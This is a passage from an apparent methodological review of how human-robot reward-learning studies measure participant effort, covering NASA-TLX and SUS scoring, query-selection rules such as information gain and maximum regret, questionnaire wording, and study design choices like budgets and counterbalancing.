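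| Condition | Raw TLX | Mean rank (1 = most preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior, no explanation | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior, no explanation | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Uninformed prior, explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior, explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The researchers analysed the scores with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the variation left over, and p is the probability of an F at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Explanations lowered the average workload score from 24.9 to 17.4 (F(1,11) = 16.37, p = 0.002). The 95% confidence interval for this 7.5-point drop, calculated from the F statistic, is roughly 3 to 12 points.

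The prior made no detectable difference to workload (F(1,11) < 0.01, p = 0.985), though this doesn't rule out an effect on some participants. Without explanations, workload scores were 0.4 points higher with the informed prior than with the uninformed one, and the reported effect size implies a margin of very roughly five points either way. A large benefit looks unlikely, plausibly because the informed prior changes which pairs of paths the robot shows, but participants who get no explanation still have to check all four features in every pair.

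The prior and the explanations both raised normalized reward after 10 queries (F(1,11) = 126.68 and 71.92, respectively; both p < 0.001). Each was about equally effective alone, and together they raised reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (interaction F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002).

Participants also rated the queries on 7-point scales after each task. They found the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026) when given explanations, but did not rate them significantly higher for covering what mattered in the task (p = 0.113).

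The final rankings favoured the two conditions with explanations, but not by enough to rule out chance (Friedman test, p = 0.231). Some participants liked being told what to look at. Others wanted to balance the features themselves, or weren't sure how much importance to give the named feature compared with the rest. A narrower question can reduce workload and still annoy people who think it is the wrong one. In the procedure the researchers describe, participants also didn't watch the robot act on what it had learned, so they had little basis for preferring the conditions that taught it best.

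### Preference queries against physical demonstrations

The October paper also compares its workload scores with those from an earlier study by the same team. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a different group of 12 people teach the coffee task to a real robot arm, a Franka Emika FR3, by holding the arm and moving it. The group was six women and six men, with a mean age of 28.5.

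All 12 participants tried three ways for the robot to ask for help. The robot asked for demonstrations with no further information, first carried out the motion it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants practised and then gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot had yet to learn about distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each condition.

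Raw scores were 28.1 with no information, 28.3 after watching the robot and 25.6 with an explanation, but these differences were not statistically significant (F(2,22) = 0.76, p = 0.480). Explanations made the demonstrations more useful for learning, but only when the algorithm treated the demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no information.

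The researchers suggest that workload hardly changed because participants moved the same arm through the same motion in every condition. This can only be part of the reason, because constant physical demand would not stop a fall in mental demand from lowering the total, and they found no significant change in any of the six items. Perhaps explanations help more with choices because people can ignore three features when comparing two paths, but still have to keep a full cup upright when moving it past a laptop.

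Merker and colleagues compared the conditions with explanations from both studies. They reported three pairs of means: raw TLX, physical demand, and the average of the other five items. The last pair can be recomputed from the first two. Raw TLX is the average of all six items, so the calculation is to multiply it by six, subtract physical demand, and divide by five.

| | Preference queries | Physical demonstrations | Difference |
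|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 17.4 | 24.2 | 6.8 |
| Sum of the six items (raw TLX × 6) | 104.4 | 145.2 | 40.8 |
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| Sum of the other five items | 100.6 | 113.5 | 12.9 |
| Mean of the other five items | 20.1 | 22.7 | 2.6 |

Physical demand accounts for 27.9 of the 40.8 points between the two sums, so 68% of the apparent advantage of preference queries comes from clicking a button being less strenuous than moving a robot arm. The difference in physical demand was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The differences in raw TLX (p = 0.205) and in the other five items (p = 0.658) were not, although two groups of 12 are too small to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction. Reporting "28% lower workload" would be arithmetically correct but misleading, because most of the reduction was in physical demand.

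The table also shows that dropping an item can change the score. Without the near-zero rating for physical demand, the mean for preference queries rises from 17.4 to 20.1, even though the answers are the same. Anyone comparing a five-item score from one paper with a six-item score from another could mistake the effect of the missing item for a real difference in workload.

Weighting the scores could have narrowed the gap instead of widening it. Suppose that everyone who gave demonstrations had picked physical demand in all five of its comparisons, that nobody who answered preference queries had ever picked it, and that the remaining picks were spread evenly. The weighted scores would be about 25.7 for demonstrations and 20.1 for preference queries, a difference of 5.6 points instead of 6.8. Physical demand would count for more in the demonstration group, but its near-zero rating would no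 longer lower the preference group's score.

The two groups differed in more than the kind of input. The demonstration group worked with a real robot and gave six demonstrations per condition, each lasting about 17 seconds, while the other group worked with a simulation on a screen and answered 20 queries. The October paper also reports 24.2 for the demonstration group, while the earlier paper reports 25.6 for what appears to be the same condition. The earlier figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the order of conditions, but that adjustment should be small in a balanced design. With 25.6 as the total, the mean of the other five items would be 24.4 instead of 22.7, and physical demand would still account for more than half of the difference between the groups.

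### Criticisms and replies

Researchers can't check a workload rating against a participant's actual workload, because no independent measure of it exists. Babaei and colleagues cite two samples of participants who only waited but still had average workload scores of 12.0 and 14.8. They also ran their own experiment with the NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a 17-item alternative that asks about specific mental processes such as short-term memory. They found little evidence that the two questionnaires agreed with each other or detected the differences that HCI researchers care about.

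Hart and Staveland anticipated the objection that workload ratings are subjective. They argue that the experience itself matters because people who feel overloaded may drop tasks or lower their standards even when the objective demands are modest. They also report that people disagree about absolute numbers but rank tasks in much the same order. This is a good defence of studies in which each participant tries every condition, such as the October experiment, where 12 people were enough to detect the effect of explanations. It is a weaker defence of comparisons between separate groups, such as the one with demonstrations. It also doesn't address how expectations affect ratings. Participants could see when they were getting an explanation, and some may have reported a lower workload because they assumed the message was there to help.

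Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers with a mean score of about 42. The October scores of 25 and 17 are already low by comparison, and 17 isn't far above the scores of the waiting samples, who did nothing. Comparisons across studies are rough, but an improved query method may have little room to lower the score further. Researchers who expect a small benefit could use more demanding tasks or measure something other than workload.

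Another criticism is that people who use the questionnaire confuse workload with task difficulty. Babaei and colleagues mention a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Some refer to the demands of the task, some to the person's effort, some to their performance, and many to a combination. Reported workload can differ even when the query is equally difficult. A participant comparing two nearly identical paths may study them for a minute and report a high workload, or guess and report a low one. Demanding tasks can hurt performance, but people who think they did badly may also remember the task as more demanding.

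Hart and Staveland answer that workload results from an interaction between the task, the circumstances and the person. Their index has three items on demands (mental, physical and temporal) and three on the person's response (performance, effort and frustration). This answer is reasonable, but it only helps if researchers report the items separately. A low total could mean that the query was easy or that the participant was bored. Low mental demand together with low effort and poor self-rated performance is at least a reason to suspect boredom. Researchers can then check whether the participant was guessing by seeing how consistently they answered repeated queries.

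The weights have also drawn criticism. A participant who makes the 15 comparisons consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top item then makes up a third of the total and the bottom item is left out, however much they really differ in importance. Babaei and colleagues call this range arguably arbitrary. They also cite an analysis that found the lower variation between people came from averaging several items, not from the weights.

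*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure, arguing that the comparisons provide information that would otherwise be lost and that the raw and weighted averages can differ considerably in particular cases, as they do for the invented participant above, with scores of 26.7 and 34.0. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that a single overall rating gives a good estimate of workload, which would make both procedures longer than necessary for a study that needs only the total.

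Even with equal weights, adding up the items assumes that they measure parts of one thing and that a step of ten points means the same everywhere on the scale. According to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, the original publication reported a test of validity but no reliability figure and no test of how the items group together. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so equal steps in the score don't represent equal steps in workload. By that reasoning, a fall from 24.9 to 17.4 shows that participants reported less workload, but not that they experienced 30% less.

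Hart and Staveland concede that the intervals between ratings may not be equal, but they defend the scale on practical grounds because the ratings responded reliably when they changed the tasks. In their validation study, the six items accounted for between 78% and 90% of the variation in participants' ratings of overall workload, depending on the kind of task. Some items overlapped heavily (mental demand and effort had a correlation of 0.76), so an average partly counts the same thing twice. They had argued earlier that such overlap does little practical harm, since sources of load that rise together also add to the burden together.

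For a reward-learning study, reporting raw TLX with all six item means seems the best compromise. It spares participants 15 comparisons per condition, and readers who distrust the total can look at the items or recompute it, as in the example above. The weights are more useful when a study compares inputs with different sources of load, such as guiding an arm and choosing between videos. Such studies should collect weights separately for each kind of input and report both raw and weighted scores.

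### Physiological measures

Sensors can track minute-by-minute changes in workload that a questionnaire at the end of a task misses. Banerjee and colleagues list heart rate, breathing and posture as measures of physical workload, and brain activity, skin conductance and pupil size as measures of mental workload. In a preference study, pupil size might show which queries took the most concentration without adding questions to the session.

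The equipment is specialized, however, and can be invasive, which is why Banerjee and colleagues relied on questionnaires for people with mobility limitations. The signals also change for reasons other than mental effort. Pushing a robot arm raises the heart rate whether or not the person is thinking hard, and pupils react to the brightness of a video. Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which different measures of workload disagreed, and reaction times and effort ratings also disagreed in Koppol and colleagues' captioning study. Researchers therefore can't use a sensor reading to determine whether a questionnaire score is right. Sensors are probably most useful for locating difficult moments within a session, alongside the NASA-TLX to measure workload for the condition as a whole and a measure of accuracy to check whether participants kept up their performance by working harder.

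## Rating the ease of questions and the usability of the system

A NASA-TLX score covers a whole condition, so it can't show which queries participants found hard, or whether the queries were the problem. Someone teaching the coffee robot might find every pair of paths easy to judge but dislike the system because each new pair takes too long to appear. Someone else might like a fast, tidy interface but keep getting pairs she can't tell apart.

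Studies need separate ratings for the query and for the system, even though both ratings may use the word "easy". In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants in one experiment whether it was easy to choose between the paths shown, and participants in another whether it was easy to train the robot with the system. Only the item about choosing measures the perceived ease of the query. The item about training also reflects the controls, the waiting and any demonstrations.

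### Choosing questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, traced many hard queries to volume removal, then a popular rule for picking them. The robot starts with a large set of feature weights that the person might have. Each answer makes some of them less plausible, and volume removal picks the query that should rule out the most on average. If $\bar{P}(q)$ is the probability of answer $q$, averaged over all the weights the robot still considers possible, the rule picks the query with the highest value of

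$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_{q} \bar{P}(q)^2$$

With two options, a query reaches the highest possible value, 0.5, when the average prediction is an even split. This can happen because half of the plausible weights strongly favour one option and half strongly favour the other, which makes the question excellent, or because the options are so similar that nobody could choose between them. The formula gives both queries the same value, and even two identical paths reach the maximum. The researchers think volume removal had worked in practice only because the software that searches for the best query tends to stop at a more informative query before it finds a useless one.

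They proposed information gain instead, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$IG(Q) = \underbrace{H(q \mid Q)}_{\text{robot's uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(q \mid w, Q)\right]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

$H$ is entropy, which for two options ranges from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The robot's uncertainty is the entropy of the answer when the weights $w$ are unknown. The person's uncertainty is the entropy that would remain if $w$ were known, averaged over the plausible weights. A good query has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

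Their example is a household robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal splits the range in half and asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The table compares that query with a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second, assuming that the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's favourite speed and that she answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$.

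| Query | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |

Volume removal can't distinguish between the two queries, but the second provides about a hundred times as much information. An easy question can still provide little information. If the robot already knew that the user liked slow movements, it could predict her answer to "2 or 8?", so its uncertainty about her answer and the information gain would both be close to zero.

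Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal and needs no separate term for ease, although the researchers also tried subtracting a penalty for each query. But "ease" here means only that the Bradley-Terry model predicts a confident answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the quality of that model limits the method.

The model could go wrong for the coffee drinker from earlier, who gives a weight of 0.8 to distance from herself and 0.6 to distance from the laptop. Suppose she first compares a path that scores 0.6 and 0.5 on these two features with one that scores 0.5 and 0.5, then compares a path that scores 0.9 and 0.1 with one that scores 0.2 and 0.9. In both comparisons, the rewards are 0.78 and 0.70, so with $\beta = 10$ the model predicts that she picks the better path 69% of the time. But she might well find one comparison much easier than the other. The first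 pair differs slightly on one feature, so she only has to spot the difference, while the second requires her to decide how much risk to the laptop she will accept for more room. In the October 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, a message about which feature to look at was enough to raise ease ratings, and a model based only on the difference in reward can't account for that effect.

### The 2019 user study

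The researchers checked their idea of ease by asking people how easy the questions were. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into a basket. Twelve taught a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, to reach for something among obstacles. Before each task, participants ranked plain-language descriptions of the features to help them answer consistently. This probably also made them behave a little more like the choice model, by encouraging them to think in terms of the robot's features.

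Each participant answered 30 queries per task, 15 from volume removal and 15 from information gain, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. After every query, they rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. This is a useful check, since a participant who sees no difference might call the choice easy because it doesn't matter what she picks.

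Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005) but not for the Fetch. After the two simulated tasks, they watched one behaviour learned from each method and said which matched their preferences better. They favoured the one from information gain in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch because computing the best motion would have taken too long.

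Mixing the queries is the best feature of this design. Participants couldn't favour the new method to be helpful, because they didn't know which queries came from it, and they rated each query before seeing what the robot had learned. One drawback is that a clear choice may feel especially easy right after an impossible one, so the gap between the methods might be smaller for people who used only one. Mixing also prevents participants from rating the workload or usability of each method, so measuring those too would require separate blocks.

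The statistics are weaker than the design. The paper shows the average ratings in a bar chart and reports p-values, so readers can't easily tell how much easier the queries were. It compares ease using a two-sample t-test, which is meant for separate groups, but the same people rated both methods. If the test treated the 225 ratings per method in a simulated task as independent, it also overstated the evidence from 15 people. A paired test on each participant's average rating for each method would avoid both problems. The result probably holds anyway, since it went the same way in three tasks and participants also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs.

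Being easier to answer than volume removal's queries is also a fairly weak standard. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) compared pure information gain with queries that also reveal what the robot has learned so far. For example, a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them shows two paths that both stack them in the right place but at different carrying heights. Ten participants taught a Fetch robot three tasks with both kinds of query, eight queries at a time. They rated the revealing queries as easier to answer (F(1,78) = 11.12, p < 0.01) and the learned behaviour as about equally good (p = 0.233). The 78 degrees of freedom again suggest that the analysis treated several ratings from each person as independent, since counting each of the ten people once would give 9.

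### Ease inferred from a simulated user

Researchers can also estimate ease without asking anyone. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, proposed a method that picks pairs of paths by how costly it would be to confuse them. The robot takes two plausible sets of weights, $w^P$ and $w^Q$, and plans the best path for each, $P$ and $Q$. The regret of choosing $P$ when $w^Q$ is correct is

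$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c(Q, w^Q)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a path, the opposite of its reward. The method adds the regret in the other direction, gives less weight to pairs that earlier answers have made implausible, and shows the person the pair with the highest total. Such paths differ a lot in cost, so the researchers expected people to tell them apart easily.

One study measured ease as the probability that a simulated user, following the Bradley-Terry model, would pick the better path. In a driving task with four features, this probability averaged 0.94 for maximum regret and 0.84 for information gain, which means about 0.6 and 1.6 wrong answers in ten queries, respectively. With more features, the averages were 0.96 and 0.92. In a task where a mobile robot crosses areas that users want it to seek out or avoid, both methods reached 0.99. The paper concludes that its results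 strongly support the claim that maximizing regret produces easy queries, but the study had no human participants, and the researchers left a user study to future work.

This evidence is somewhat circular. In the simulation, a query is easy when the two paths differ greatly in reward, and the method searches for such pairs. The simulation confirms that the method finds them, which is useful because a search can fail. But it can't show that people would find these queries easier, since paths with very different rewards may also differ on every feature at once, giving the person more to weigh up.

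Participants' ratings of which queries are easier have so far matched the model's predictions, in the few cases where researchers collected both. In the 2019 study, simulated users made fewer mistakes with information gain, and participants rated its queries as easier. In *Here's What I've Learned*, simulated users chose "I don't know" slightly less often for the revealing queries, and participants also rated those as easier. So maximum regret may well produce queries that people find easier, but we can't tell how much easier from its 10-point advantage in predicted accuracy.

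Both sets of simulations also suggest that ease declines during a session. Early queries can offer very different paths, but later ones require users to distinguish finer differences, so simulated users became less accurate or said "I don't know" more often. A single average can hide this decline. If one method stops after 5 queries and another after 15, the longer session may get a lower average ease rating simply because it includes more late queries. Collecting ratings after every query lets researchers compare the fifth query from one method with the fifth from the other.

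### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke's SUS consists of ten statements about a whole system, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Beyond Usability* (2026), a study of social robots, prints all ten. The odd-numbered statements are positive: participants would like to use the system frequently, find it easy to use, find its functions well integrated, think most people would learn it quickly, and feel confident using it. The even-numbered statements are negative: the system is unnecessarily complex, requires a technical person's support, is too inconsistent, is cumbersome, and takes a lot of learning before participants can get going.

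*Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026) gives the scoring formula, where $r_i$ is the rating of statement $i$:

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} (r_i - 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{even}} (5 - r_i)\right]$$

Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 3 points for each of the ten statements, which gives a final score of 30 × 2.5 = 75. Someone who ticks 5 for every statement without reading gets 20 points for the positive statements and none for the negative ones, which gives a final score of 20 × 2.5 = 50. The alternating wording therefore prevents careless agreement from producing a high score. However, it also means that a participant who intends to answer 1 to a negative statement but ticks 5 by mistake lowers the final score by 10 points.

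The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. Researchers usually compare it with an average of about 68. *Avenir-UX* (2026), a paper on automated usability testing, describes a grading scale based on 446 studies and more than 5,000 responses. Few of those respondents were probably teaching a robot their preferences, so 68 is only a rough guide for reward learning. A small study also gives an imprecise comparison with that average. If 12 participants' scores have a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 17, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61 to 83.

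The SUS is a poor way to compare query methods that share an interface. In a comparison of volume removal and information gain, participants would see the same two videos, press the same buttons and read the same instructions, so they would have little reason to change their answers about integration, technical support or how much they had to learn. Better queries might affect their answers about ease, confidence, cumbersomeness and frequent use. If those four answers each improved by half a step, the total would rise by 4 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 5 points, which is easy to miss in a small study. A single question about how easy it was to choose between the paths would measure the same improvement more directly.

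The score does respond to changes in the interface. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) tested a tool for programming robots with behaviour trees, which are branching diagrams of actions and conditions. The mean score was 69.2 for the full version, 51.8 without the language model and 51.5 without the planner. Removing either of two other components didn't lower the score. Participants who already knew behaviour trees gave every version higher scores, so a study that compares separate groups should check that the groups have similar experience.

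Few, if any, reward-learning studies from 2025 and 2026 report a SUS score. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own usability questions for the vibration study. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which compares ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they prefer, used the NASA-TLX. Many methods are never tested with participants. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

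The closest recent example is probably *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025), where participants told a robot how likely objects were to be in different places. The problem is related but different, because participants reported facts they had just learned rather than their own wishes. They watched a tutorial on an interface, studied the true probabilities, entered them, and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers measured each interface's usability with the SUS and also recorded the time spent, three ratings of mental load and the accuracy of participants' entries.

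A reward-learning study could use the same combination when its interfaces differ. For instance, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces single pairs with a circular chart from which users pick whole groups of behaviours to compare. The paper describes pairwise comparison as easy to understand but laborious. The chart lets users give several preferences at once, but they have to learn a more complicated screen, and several SUS statements cover that kind of burden.

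Some statements still fit reward learning awkwardly. Most people presumably hope to teach a robot once and then leave it alone, so they may not want to use even an excellent teaching system frequently. In the swarm-programming study, the statement about wanting to use the system frequently had a mean of 4.05, lower than those about ease (4.30), confidence (4.40) and quick learning (4.55). It is better to keep all ten statements, since dropping one breaks the comparison with other studies, but the mean for each statement is worth reporting.

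### Home-made scales

Most reward-learning researchers write their own items, which can ask about exactly what changed between conditions. Whether the answers mean what the researchers think they mean depends largely on the wording. These items come from published studies:

| Item | Study | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system was easy to use" | Zhang and colleagues | Covers everything participants did, including tuning vibrations by hand | It was easy to choose between the two vibrations |
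| "How satisfied are you with the final recommended signal?" | Zhang and colleagues | The answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | I am satisfied with the recommended vibration |
| "How long did it take for the robot to adapt to your feedback?" | *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) | Assumes that the robot adapted | The robot changed its behaviour in response to my feedback |
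| "The robot kept asking things I thought it already knew" | *Here's What I've Learned* | Meant to measure lack of improvement, but a robot can improve and still repeat itself | The robot did not learn from my answers |

The last item comes from a study that tested its own questionnaire. *Here's What I've Learned* measured five qualities with two statements each, one positive and one negative, and checked whether the answers agreed using Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items, with the negative ones reversed,

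$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the sum. When people answer the items in the same way, the sum varies much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. The researchers accepted values above 0.7. The two statements about ease ("I found it easy to answer the robot's questions" and "The robot's questions were hard to answer") reached 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74 if both items vary equally.

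The two statements about improvement had an alpha of only 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between them. The researchers suspected that participants had interpreted the statements in different ways and left them out of the statistical analysis. If they had included only one of the statements, they would have had no warning of this problem. A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures the right thing, since participants can consistently answer a question the researchers didn't mean to ask, but using two statements per quality is an easy way to catch the worst cases.

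Single items also tend to show ceiling effects. Ease of use in the vibration study averaged 6.69 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.48. With 13 participants and whole-number answers, nine people must have answered 7 and four answered 6. A much better system could have raised the average by only 0.31. The exception was the item on whether the confidence rating had helped participants make decisions, which averaged 5.62 with a standard deviation of 1.89. Zhang and colleagues explain that the ratings affect the final recommendation but bring no benefit that participants would notice during the session, so many of them had little basis for an answer.

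Liking the final result can also make people remember the process as easier. In the vibration study, participants rated ease at the end, on the same questionnaire as their satisfaction with the vibration recommended for them. Those who liked the vibration may therefore have rated the 40 comparisons that led to it as easier than they had found them. *Here's What I've Learned* avoided this by asking participants about the questions before playing back the learned behaviour, which it asked about separately.

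Participants don't always rate the system they prefer as easier to use. When Bıyık and colleagues compared preference queries with demonstrations in 2020, they asked about ease after participants had watched the trained robots, yet the preferred system was not rated significantly easier (p = 0.297). The long waits may have offset any goodwill. The system also used volume removal, and one participant found its queries tricky to understand. Collecting ease ratings both before and after the playback would have shown whether seeing the result changed them.

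Participants may also want to please the experimenter, particularly if the person handing out the questionnaire built the robot. Studies with only one system are the most vulnerable to this bias, because polite participants can give the system high marks and there are no marks for another system to compare them with. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* asks how the robot's "learning capabilities" affected the experience, wording that also hints at what the researchers hope to hear.

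Hiding which method is new helps when the methods look alike, as they did in the 2019 study. Participants can easily tell typing an instruction from choosing between two videos, so studies that compare such methods have to rely on neutral descriptions of both and on questionnaires that participants complete in private. The 2024 study also asked participants which method they preferred overall, and why. Someone who is too polite to give either method a low rating still has to pick one, and her reason may show whether she was thinking about the questions, the waiting or the robot's final behaviour.

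## Designing the study: whose reward, what budget and how many participants

After choosing their measures, researchers must decide what participants will teach the robot, when each session ends, who uses which method and how many people to recruit. Any of these decisions can change which method appears to take less effort.

### Whose reward to learn

A study can tell participants what the robot should do, or let them teach it what they like. With an assigned objective, researchers know the true reward function and can calculate normalized reward, as Merker and colleagues did for the coffee task. But participants have to learn and remember the objective, which people teaching their own robots don't have to do.

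*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes how much preparation participants can need. Online workers played a delivery game in which a van gained $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost up to $3 per move depending on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. They practised on maps that each taught one or two rules, played the real map twice, answered 40 to 50 preference queries and took a comprehension test. The researchers removed people who did badly on the test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

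Removing participants who failed the test makes sense in a study of how well an algorithm learns, but it could bias a study of effort, because those participants may have found the task hardest. Reporting workload both with and without them is safer.

An answer that contradicts the assigned reward isn't always a mistake, because even participants who understand the reward may not answer the way the usual model predicts. That model scores each path by adding up the reward along it. A car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet therefore scores higher than a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, though most people would probably prefer the scrape. In the delivery game, a model that scored each path by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones predicted people's answers better (a prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing).

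Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people answered without changing the assigned reward. Answers moved closer to a chosen preference model when the researchers showed people a score for each path, trained them to calculate that score or, in some settings, only reworded the question. A comparison of query methods should therefore use the same wording throughout, unless it is testing the wording.

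In one experiment, participants learned a scoring rule in the delivery game and then applied it in a second game with different rewards. The simpler rule, adding up the rewards, carried over to the second game, but a harder rule about the quality of decisions did not. The researchers suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game tired participants, who did report more trouble focusing. Preparing participants can apparently be a large part of a study's workload.

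Merker and colleagues kept this burden small by repeating the four objectives before each condition. However, participants got a verbal description and three example paths, while the researchers calculated normalized reward from exact weights. A participant who understood the instructions could still lower the score by giving the person more weight and the laptop less than the researchers did.

The assigned objective may also have made explanations look more helpful than they would be in real use. A participant whom the robot asks to focus on the laptop can stop trying to keep all four of the experimenter's instructions in mind. Someone judging the paths by her own taste has no such instructions to remember, so explanations might reduce her workload by less than the 7.5 points seen in the study.

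Letting people teach their own preferences avoids these problems but leaves only indirect measures of accuracy. In their 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "Trajectory A better aligns with my preferences than trajectory B", and describe A as the path from their new method. People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) mentions an experiment in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% agreed with a negatively worded version. If A came from the new method for every participant, this tendency could account for some of its advantage. Randomly swapping the labels would remove the problem.

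If a study mainly measures how much effort a method saves, an assigned objective seems the better choice, because researchers can check directly that the method doesn't lose accuracy. Participants could then teach their own preferences in a short block at the end, with a few queries held back to test the result. This would show whether the findings depend on the objective being assigned.

### What to hold equal

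Researchers also have to decide whether to compare methods at the same number of queries, the same number of minutes or the same accuracy. In an invented example, Method S computes every query from scratch and takes 60 seconds per query in total, while Method Q picks from ready-made queries and takes 15 seconds.

| Queries answered | Method S: minutes | Method S: normalized reward | Method Q: minutes | Method Q: normalized reward |
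|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.93 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.94 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 120 | 120 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.90 |

If everyone answers 20 queries, S reaches a higher normalized reward than Q (0.90 versus 0.75). If everyone gets 10 minutes, Q reaches the higher reward (0.85 versus 0.80). If everyone continues until the normalized reward reaches 0.90, S is faster, taking 20 minutes compared with 30 for Q.

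The result also depends on the size of the budget and the target. With 20 minutes instead of 10, S scores higher than Q, 0.90 to 0.88. With a target of 0.80 instead of 0.90, Q is faster, reaching it between 5 and 10 minutes, while S needs the full 10. A paper could report any one of these comparisons accurately and still mislead readers about the others.

Results also depend on the budget. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants the total reward of each path, the algorithm learned near-optimal behaviour more often than from the control group's answers at every data set size except the largest, where the two did equally well. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped most after a small number of queries. Accuracy then declined because answers about the neglected feature gave the robot no information about how to balance it against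 the others. The user study stopped at 10 queries per task, so a longer session might have reduced or even reversed the advantage of explanations.

Giving each method the same number of queries is reasonable when the methods share an interface and take about as long to compute, so that only the content of the queries differs. Giving each method the same amount of time suits methods that take different kinds of input, such as demonstrations and choices, because their queries aren't comparable. Running each method until it reaches a fixed accuracy measures effort most directly, but the software has to know the true reward to recognize when to stop. When participants teach their own preferences, the session could end when they say they are satisfied, though some will stop because they are bored.

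Researchers who log the time and content of every answer can later calculate how accurate each method was after any number of queries or minutes. They can't do the same for workload, because a NASA-TLX score for a 40-query session doesn't show what participants would have reported after 20. The budget should therefore match the session length at which workload matters, and researchers can use the log to calculate accuracy at other lengths.

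### Who uses which method, and in what order

Each participant uses every method in a within-subjects design and only one in a between-subjects design. Within-subjects designs suit questionnaires about effort because researchers can compare each person's ratings across methods.

The drawback is that people change during a session. Suppose workload falls by 3 points each time participants repeat a task because they get used to it. If everyone used four methods in the same order, the last would score 9 points lower than the first, a larger difference than the effect of explanations in the coffee study. A few practice queries before each condition reduce this drift, and counterbalancing spreads the rest evenly over the methods.

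Counterbalancing means giving different participants different orders. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but Merker and colleagues used a Williams Latin square, which needs only four. One such square is 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each condition appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others once. With twelve participants, each order is used three times. Merker and colleagues also had half of the participants start each condition with the laptop task and half with the person task.

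Counterbalancing can't remove carry-over, where using one method changes how people respond to another. Every condition of the coffee study included the same two tasks, so a participant who had read that the robot was unsure about the laptop could remember this in a later condition without explanations. Suppose explanations lower workload by 8 points, but people who have already seen them keep half of the benefit when they go without. Participants who start without explanations then show a difference of 8 points, and those who start with them show a difference of 4. With equal numbers in each order, the average difference is 6 points instead of 8. Comparing only each person's first condition would avoid this, but with 12 participants and four conditions, that leaves three people per condition.

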